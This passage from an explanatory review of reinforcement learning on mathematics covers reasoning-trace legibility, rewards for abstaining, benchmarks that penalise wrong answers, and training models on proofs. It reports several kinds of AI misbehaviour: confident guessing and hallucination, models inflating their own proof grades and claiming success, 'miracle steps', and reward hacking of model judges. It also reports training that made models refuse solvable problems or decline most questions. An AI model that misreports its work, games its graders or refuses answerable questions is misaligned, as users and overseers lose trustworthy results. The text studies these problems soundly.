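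Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could use the traces. They gave two small models progressively longer opening parts of a correct trace, had them finish the problem each time, and averaged their accuracy. This average, called transfer utility, is high if the trace's early and middle steps already help. In a second test, a small model judged whether traces were correct. Some contained errors the researchers had inserted, and others came from problems that most of the reasoning models had failed. The table shows results for three of the 12 models they compared. The last two columns give an F1 score on mathematics, which would be 1 if the judge flagged every wrong trace and no right ones.

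| Model | Average accuracy | Transfer utility rank | Judge's F1, inserted errors | Judge's F1, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.90 | 0.85 |

GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its traces were nearly the least useful to weaker readers. Emmons and colleagues' rater had given the same model 99.7% for legibility, so a trace can be easy for a strong reader to follow and still leave out what a weaker reader needs.

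The evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and transfer utility is weak. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that there is one, based on a correlation of −0.39, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models and the top three for transfer utility. The correlation calculated from the 12 models' overall rankings is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. Trace length correlated more strongly with transfer utility (0.68), and GPT-OSS-120B writes comparatively short traces. The models also differ in size, data and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLVR as OpenAI's experiment did.

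A clearer result is that common rewards do not measure this kind of legibility. Roytburg and colleagues scored traces with three reward models, two trained on preferences and one that rates individual steps. On problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved, the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility, so a developer who optimised for them would have no particular reason to expect traces that help a weaker reader.

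In a smaller study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate explanations for five questions about events that overlapped in time. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. Participants rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces 3.5 out of 5 for being easy to follow, compared with 4.8 for short explanations that a program had built from the relevant facts. They also found R1's traces far more mentally demanding.

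The same researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on each kind of explanation. R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four, while the program's explanations were among the least effective. A developer who chose training examples by the resulting accuracy would usually have picked the ones people found hardest to read. This fine-tuning involved no reinforcement learning, so selecting data for accuracy can favor less legible explanations, just as rewarding correct answers can.

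GPT-4o-mini's summaries of R1's traces, each under 100 words, scored 4.5 for being easy to follow. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from how the traces were written, and an ordinary prompt to a second model was enough to reduce it. But Bhambri and colleagues summarised only traces that had reached the right answer, and participants rated how well they understood the summaries but didn't have to find mistakes in them. A summary of a wrong solution might be just as easy to follow and leave out the step containing the mistake.

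## Rewards that give no credit for "I don't know"

A reader who cannot find the mistake in a wrong solution is often better off with no solution. But the usual RLVR reward gives a model no credit for declining to answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the average reward is p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher average reward whenever p is above zero, even if the model picks a random date for a stranger's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

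Deducting points for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns

p − k(1 − p)

on average, which beats abstaining only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the penalty should be k = t/(1 − t). That is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

Take a well-calibrated model with 100 questions to answer. Its confidence is 0.9 on 60 of them and 0.2 on the other 40. If it answers everything, it should get 62 right and 38 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 doubtful ones, it should get 54 right and 6 wrong. The average scores are:

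| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers everything | Abstains on the doubtful 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 54 |
| 1 | 24 | 48 |
| 3 | −52 | 36 |

Without a penalty for errors, the model that guesses scores higher, even though it gives more than six times as many wrong answers. Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

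Guessing is harmful because models can produce plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models will do so even if their training text contains no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer those it has not seen. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how much the data is missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The proof assumes a weak form of calibration, which pretraining encourages. A system could avoid all errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would predict ordinary text poorly. Models have to learn reliable abstention mostly in later training, where the usual RLVR reward discourages it.

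### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how RLVR affects abstention. They trained four models on about 40,000 maths problems, mostly from competitions, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 word problems, 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and 246 altered competition problems. OpenAI's o3-mini altered these problems by removing or blurring something essential, such as by replacing the set of whole numbers from 1 to 2015 with a set of "some positive integers".

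After RLVR, every model refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this drop in refusals the hallucination tax.

They then repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions. On these, the model earned a reward of 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. On the other 90%, it still earned 1 only for a correct answer. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions each model refused, first after ordinary RLVR and then after RLVR with this mixture.

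| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

In the three larger models, mixing unanswerable problems into the training set raised refusal rates well above their levels before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems reached 0.85, up from 0.30. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set, when its average refusal rate jumped to about 0.9. A larger share gives training more chances to reward a refusal, which may matter for a model that seldom refuses.

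The mixture made some models worse at problems they could have solved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on GSM8K and from 0.57 to 0.50 on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, but stayed at 0.72 on MATH-500. The drop on GSM8K, which has 1,320 questions, is too large to be chance. AMC23 is less reliable. The smallest model lost 10 points on it while hardly learning to refuse, so refusals can't explain that loss. A higher share of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy further. When they made up 50% of the mixture, the Llama model's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

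The reward explains why a model might refuse a problem that has a solution. Under the mixture, the expected reward for answering is the probability that the problem is solvable and the answer is right, while the expected reward for refusing is the probability that the problem is unsolvable. If a model's estimates for a very hard problem are 5% and 10%, refusing has the higher expected reward. Errors in the training data may also have led the model to refuse more solvable problems. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten, about 13% failed. Some of those were presumably still solvable, so training would have rewarded the model for refusing them.

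The habit of refusing clearly transferred to factual questions, even though the training data contained only mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but the experiment can't show whether they learned to judge which factual questions to refuse. All five tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question, including one about the capital of France, would have scored 1.00 on the factual test.

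The tax appeared even though the models were instructed to abstain. RLVR may have destroyed their ability to notice missing information, or they may notice it and still invent an answer because training rewarded only answers. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking the trained models directly whether each problem has enough information to solve it.

### Rewarding abstention on any question

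Under Shi and colleagues' reward, a model still gets nothing for admitting that it cannot solve a solvable problem. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that makes "I don't know" acceptable for any question. Under this binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), a second model compares each response with relevant web pages. The response earns 0 if the second model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

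This reverses the guessing problem. An answer now earns p on average, while "I don't know" always earns 1, so a model trained on the reward alone would do best by never answering. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a penalty for moving away from the original model, as in RLHF. In the ideal case, the probabilities of two responses with the same reward keep their original ratio. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 75% of the time and abstains 5% of the time. If training eliminates the wrong answers, the model will be right 80% of the time and abstain the other 20%. If the original model never answers a question correctly, the trained model will always abstain on it.

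Real training roughly followed the same pattern. On PopQA, the test of factual recall, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of the total, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, wrong answers fell from 50% to 28% and right answers from about 49% to 44%.

The model tended to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong. Accuracy on the PopQA questions it chose to answer rose from 22% to 40%, whereas random abstention would have left it at 22%. A prompt that requires a best guess can undo the abstention. Under that prompt, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the model had kept its knowledge. The original model had the same option to say "I don't know" and seldom used it, so it was training, not the prompt, that taught the model to act on information about its own likely errors.

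In longer answers, the model learned to leave out claims. The average number of factual claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Its score on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, fell only from 54.7 to 53.9. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the percentage of claims that the web pages supported, the score fell to 42.2, because the model shifted towards safe generalities and true but irrelevant statements.

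Binary RAR has a similar weakness if the penalty for moving away from the original model is too small. The model then writes very short answers, which contain few errors because they contain little information. Chen and colleagues also planned to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the losses elsewhere are small partly because of when they stopped.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a value r between them. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better when p is below (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with four options plus "I don't know". The last two columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong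 answers and abstentions.

| r | Confidence threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The thresholds explain most of these results. With four options, a random guess has a 0.25 chance of being right, so at r = −0.5 abstaining gains nothing over guessing. Granite was right 47% of the time when it had to answer. Once the threshold rose above that level, it abstained on most questions, and at r = 0.3 it stopped answering. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, so it kept answering at every value of r.

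Whether training with r = 0.3 improved Qwen depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Before training, with the same option to abstain, Qwen answered 65% of questions correctly and 27% incorrectly. Training lowered both figures by about 17 points, so the extra abstentions replaced answers that were right about half the time. That helps users who want answers only when they are at least 65% likely to be right, but it withholds useful answers from users who would accept a 50% chance. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

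Reinforcement learning alone could not teach Granite to abstain on open-ended mathematics. Before training, the model said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it never abstained and was right 66% of the time. Jha and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning before RLVR, replacing a random 30% of the example answers with "I don't know". The resulting model, trained with a different value of r, abstained on 39% of problems, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. Teaching it to abstain therefore removed many more right answers than wrong ones. It was right on 57% of the problems it attempted, compared with 66% for the model that answered everything.

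### Changing the benchmarks

A developer can train a model with a reward that gives credit for "I don't know", but the model will lose points on most public tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Specialised hallucination tests exist, but they have little influence if the main tests all favour guessing.

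Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to deduct points for errors and to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. This changes the penalty for a wrong answer, unlike reforms such as benchmarks that grade mathematical proofs, which change what counts as a right answer. A model can adapt to a stated threshold, so the same model could be best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make their models.

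Ideally, the penalty for an error would match the harm it causes, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task. An assistive metric, which measures how well people do with the model's help, could capture some of that harm directly. If a wrong answer misleads a person and "I don't know" sends them to a better source, their results should differ.

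Kalai and colleagues' argument for reform is theoretical, and they did not test whether changing a benchmark changes the models that developers build. However, three of the four worked at OpenAI and presumably had some knowledge of how developers respond to scores.

A benchmark with such a penalty appeared two months later, in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. It consists of 6,000 questions with short answers on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no access to the web, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is

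Index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero.

The new scoring changed the ranking. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at launch, at 39% each. But GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions incorrectly, which gave it a score near −10. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 36% correctly but ranked first with a score of 4.8, because it answered only about 31% incorrectly and abstained on most of the rest. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

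### Low hallucination rates without much knowledge

AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. A model can keep this rate low by rarely answering. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but it still gave more wrong answers (about 22% of all questions) than right ones (16%).

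A model can have a fairly low hallucination rate even when most of the answers it gives are wrong. MiniCPM5-2B, a small open model, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). About 70% of the answers it gave were wrong, yet its hallucination rate was 22%. The smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models in the summer of 2026, at 1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes its score of −1, the best for its size, to declining most questions.

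The main index is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth at launch. That ranking is partly reasonable, because most of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, and their users might have been better off with no answers. But it is not evidence that the model refusing every question is capable. Reporting accuracy and the share of questions attempted alongside the index avoids most of the confusion.

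### Whether the new score changed the models

Scores on AA-Omniscience rose quickly in the year after its release, and the published figures suggest a cause other than developers training models to abstain in response to the penalty. The table compares models from two families on the original version of the test. The shares of wrong answers, GPT-5's index and the newer models' hallucination rates are calculated from rounded scores, including those Artificial Analysis gave for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.

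| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 61% | 24% | about 62% |
| GPT-5 (high) | −10 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 20 | 57% | 37% | about 86% |

Both families improved because the newer models knew more. When they lacked the right answer, they were more likely than their predecessors to give a wrong one. If Claude Opus 5 had kept Opus 4.1's hallucination rate, its index would have been about 42 instead of 37. The comparison is imperfect because a better-informed model misses different questions, which may be more likely to prompt a wrong answer. Still, these results give no sign that greater caution drove the gains.

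Google's newest models better fit the idea of a shift towards abstention. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most right, 68%, but about 22% wrong, and came third with an index of 46. On accuracy alone, Fable would lead Carbon by nine points. Another Gemini 4 model, Argon, shows the drawback of abstaining more. It had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 4%, but its index was not in the top three, so its accuracy must have been below 50%.

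These figures do not show why Carbon abstains so readily. Google may have rewarded abstention because of this benchmark, because users complained about false answers, or as a side effect of something else. No developer seems to have said publicly that it trained a model to raise this score. Developers could have done so, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced the release of 600 of the questions to help them build more reliable models. They apparently did not just train on the published questions, because scores on the public and private questions were almost identical across 86 models, with a mean difference of 0.2 points. That rules out widespread memorisation, but training a model to abstain in general would raise both scores equally.

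Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that reports such a score itself. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists AA-Omniscience among three tests of factual knowledge for which the key figure was right answers minus wrong ones. Even so, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

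AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis's general ranking, so wrong answers can lower a model's overall place. This gives developers a larger incentive to reduce wrong answers than a specialised test would. Kalai and colleagues asked for something similar, but they wanted penalties added to established tests rather than a new test with a penalty. The training experiments show that a reward for abstention can change a model's behaviour within a few hundred steps. It is still unclear whether public scores lead developers to use such a reward, because the scores have risen for several reasons at once.

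## From rewarding final answers to rewarding proofs

The link between a new test and a new reward is easier to trace in mathematics than for abstention. In early 2025, leading models rivalled top human competitors in contests marked only on the final answer, but most scored below 5% when experts marked their written proofs. By November, DeepSeek had published a way to train a model on the quality of its proofs, and other teams soon built on it.

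### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

A reward for the final answer can reinforce faulty working, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right number. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind base model on GSM8K's grade-school word problems in two ways. One version imitated human-written solutions, so it received feedback on every step. The other generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer, even if their working was wrong.

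The model trained with feedback on steps and the model trained with feedback on answers gave wrong final answers about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%). Annotators then checked the working in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model. They found mistakes in 11.4% of the solutions from the model trained on steps and 19.8% of those from the model trained on answers. One solution stated that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then correctly multiplied 6 by 2. The size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators found it, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

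Language models could sometimes learn to produce good steps without human feedback on those steps. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed more often with human judgements of the steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%), probably because a bad step is easier to recognise than a wrong final answer. Training a language model with this reward model, instead of directly checking its final answers, cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. A reward model trained on human judgements of each step did no better. But in grade-school mathematics a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer, and Uesato and colleagues warn that feedback on answers and feedback on steps may differ more in other subjects.

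### Marking proofs by hand

The answer to a proof problem is the reasoning itself. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest of six proof problems. Testing began in March 2025, within hours of the problems' release, and eventually covered 11 models. The prompt asked for every step and warned that human judges would mark the result. Each model attempted each problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges marked each solution out of 7, using a scheme they had prepared in advance.

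The table gives some of the average totals out of 42, along with the totals when two OpenAI models did the marking.

| Model | Human judges | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
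| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

Petrov and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini as close to saturating AIME, the final-answer contest that students take to qualify for the USAMO. On the USAMO, the same two models scored 25% and 19%.

Some of that gap reflects harder problems, since a model that cannot find the right approach would also fail a hard question with a numerical answer. But many of the errors were ones that a reward for final answers never penalises. The models' algebra and arithmetic were generally sound, but they checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, or called a crucial step trivial and skipped it. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem. QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition in problem 5, then put only 2 in a box as its final answer.

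The last two columns of the table show why developers could not simply start rewarding proofs. Reinforcement learning needs far more marks than experts can supply, and the available models were poor judges. Even with a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. Training on such marks would have done little to make a model's proofs valid.

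### Training a judge, then a prover

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore began by training a judge, which they call a verifier. They collected 17,503 proof problems from an online forum, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with minor gaps 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives a score. If its score is s′ and the mathematicians' score is s, its reward is

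1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians score the lists of faults too, trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those scores, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the fault lists, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. Because the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's score, part of that gain could come from learning what scores well rather than from listing faults more accurately.

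The next stage trained the model that writes proofs, the generator, using the verifier's score as its reward. When asked to judge its own proofs, the generator tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had it follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format. If the verifier gives the proof a score of s, the generator gives itself s′ and the meta-verifier scores the assessment at m, the reward is

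R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

provided that the response follows the required format. Suppose m is 1. A correct proof that the generator rates as correct earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits the failure and nothing if it claims success. If a proof has a probability p of being correct and is otherwise worthless, claiming success earns p on average and admitting failure earns 0.24 + 0.52p, so claiming success pays only when p is above 0.5. A test that deducts a point for each wrong answer sets the same threshold. But here the generator keeps the reward for its proof whatever it says about it, so doubt gives it no reason to stop trying.

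As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Checking an alleged fault is easier than finding one, so the team could automate the scoring. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether each reported fault was real. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure fully replaced human scoring. OpenAI's prover-verifier game, by contrast, used known final answers to train a much weaker verifier.

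### Competition results

Mathematicians gave DeepSeekMath-V2's best proofs full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal score. The model scored 74% on China's 2024 olympiad, also enough for gold, and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90.

These scores depended on a long search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the 64 best, using eight different critiques of each, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues also compared single attempts on 91 easier problems, where DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics they tested. But their own verifier graded the proofs, and they had trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to satisfy earlier versions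 of it.

Google and OpenAI had already reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with proofs in ordinary language, but Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, note that the training behind such systems remains largely undisclosed. NVIDIA has revealed more about its training in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which describes training one version of Nemotron 3 Ultra with DeepSeek's reward, without the part for self-assessment. Official graders gave a system that combined this version with two others 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold threshold.

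Other systems also got perfect scores on the same problems. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the official process gave full marks to systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. An investor also reported full marks for four other systems, but Jurnalul notes that AI agents had marked those proofs. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 also solved all six problems, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the AI audits of its proofs. The contest can therefore no longer distinguish between the best systems.

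The perfect scores are weak evidence of which rewards produced them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) points out that Huawei and Xiaohongshu have not published enough detail to compare their models' size, computation or number of attempts.

### Separating the reward from size and search

Between the 2025 USAMO and the 2026 IMO, developers changed much more than the reward. Proof scores had begun to rise before DeepSeek published its method. The May 2025 version of R1 scored six times as much as the original. Search can also raise scores a great deal without any training. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, GLM 5.2 went from 20.7 to 32.0 points on the 2026 IMO when the researchers changed only the harness, the software that runs the model and organises its work.

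The best evidence at a fixed model size comes from Qu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 7,500 proofs generated by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a small OpenAI model grading each proof out of 7 against a marking scheme written for that problem. The table shows percentage scores on two sets of proof problems, graded by Gemini 3 Pro, and one set of olympiad problems with final answers.

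| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (4B) | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on proofs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning on proofs | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| The same model with a long search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 27.6 | 26.1 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 34.1 | 33.7 | 70.5 |
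| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

Training on proofs changed the model's relative strengths as well as its overall ability. Without search, the final model matched Qwen3-30B on final answers but scored 12 and 19 points higher on the two proof benchmarks. It also scored higher on proofs than a model almost 60 times its size, but lower on final answers, so size can't explain its advantage in proofs.

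Imitation accounts for nearly all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench and more than half of the gain on ProofBench. It barely affected final answers, so the model may mainly have learned to write out arguments that it could already find. That would improve more than presentation, because a proof with a missing step is missing content. The person who reviewed the starting model's proofs also found circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, which more polished prose would not have fixed.

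Reinforcement learning then added 12 points on ProofBench and 10 on final answers, although the training had included no answer-only questions. Part of this gain may have come from the model finishing more of its solutions. After fine-tuning, it often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and early in reinforcement learning about 60% of its attempts hit the length limit. Reinforcement learning then shortened its output. Qu and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a reward for final answers, so their experiment cannot show how much of the gain depended on marking proofs.

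The long search raised the model's score on IMO-ProofBench by 17 points, almost as much as all the training had, but used 22 times as many tokens. Searches on this scale have become common. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) tests a 30-billion-parameter model with a search modelled on DeepSeek's, starting from 128 proofs per problem. A published score may therefore depend as much on the search as on the reward.

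Moshkov and colleagues held the model's size and the search procedure fixed. On 30 problems worth 210 points, the general version of Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 162, a version fine-tuned on proofs scored 165, and the version with the proof reward scored 180. This suggests that the reward helped even a very large model, with 550 billion parameters. However, the versions made the same number of attempts but not attempts of the same length. In the first round of a related run, the version with the proof reward generated about two and a half times as many tokens as the general version for the same number of attempts, so some of its 18-point advantage over the general version may come from longer reasoning.

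A more direct test changes only the reward. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer with a version that also scored the reasoning against a list of criteria for each problem. The second version gave better results on all four mathematical benchmarks, especially when the researchers checked the reasoning as well as the answer. It also reduced "miracle steps", jumps to the right answer without a valid derivation, by 71%. This is the strongest evidence that the reward itself matters. However, the criteria contain more information about a problem than its answer does, and the model may have learned partly from that.

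It is unclear how far *Proof or Bluff?* prompted these changes. Qu and colleagues cite it when they explain why models need training on proofs, and Jasper Dekoninck worked on both projects. Shao and colleagues don't cite it, although they cite later work by some of the same researchers. Uesato and colleagues had documented the weakness of rewarding final answers more than two years earlier, when models still struggled with grade-school problems. By 2025, few contests with final answers were still hard for models, which gave developers a stronger reason to address this weakness.

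### Mistakes that model judges miss

Model judges have improved a great deal since o3-mini gave itself 19.5 points for proofs worth 0.9, but they still miss some of the same mistakes. At the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's internal verifiers estimated the system's score at about 32 points, against an official 30. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 later gave the same estimate, and both panels gave too much credit to the same two proofs. If judges from four developers miss the same mistakes, adding more judges to the reward may not stop a model from learning to make them.

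Training on proofs also changed how Nemotron judged them. In a test on 300 difficult proofs, the general version accepted 32% of the wrong ones, while the version trained with the proof reward accepted 12%. But the latter also rejected 64% of the correct proofs, up from 23%, so it was stricter but not clearly better at telling right from wrong. NVIDIA's system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts from this version and the fine-tuned one were favourable. That reduced the share of wrong proofs accepted to about 1%, but raised the share of correct proofs rejected to 81%. One of the 25 proofs the system accepted was still worthless, because there was a counterexample to its main claim.

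A model can learn to please its judge even when the judge follows a detailed marking scheme. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which judges using the scheme preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Qu and colleagues looked for this problem in a sample of QED-Nano's proofs. Their human marker agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on most problems and found no clear sign that QED-Nano had learned to exploit it, though Gemini occasionally gave higher marks.

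Formal checking removes the need for a model to judge proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check, and rewards individual steps as well as the whole proof. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) applies a similar idea to logic problems in ordinary language. For each step, the model must state the premises, the conclusion and the rule that connects them. These checks are much harder to fool, but they require reasoning in a form that a program can read, unlike the ordinary mathematical prose of the olympiad proofs that people marked. A formal checker can also reject an otherwise valid argument over a small slip.

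## Whether reinforcement learning on mathematics improves other skills

Developers often use mathematics for RLVR because a program can check the answers, but most people want help with other things. If the training teaches a general skill, such as working through a problem step by step, it should also improve programming, planning and answers to medical questions. If it mostly teaches mathematical habits, the model may get no better at other tasks, or may get worse.

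### A survey of reasoning models

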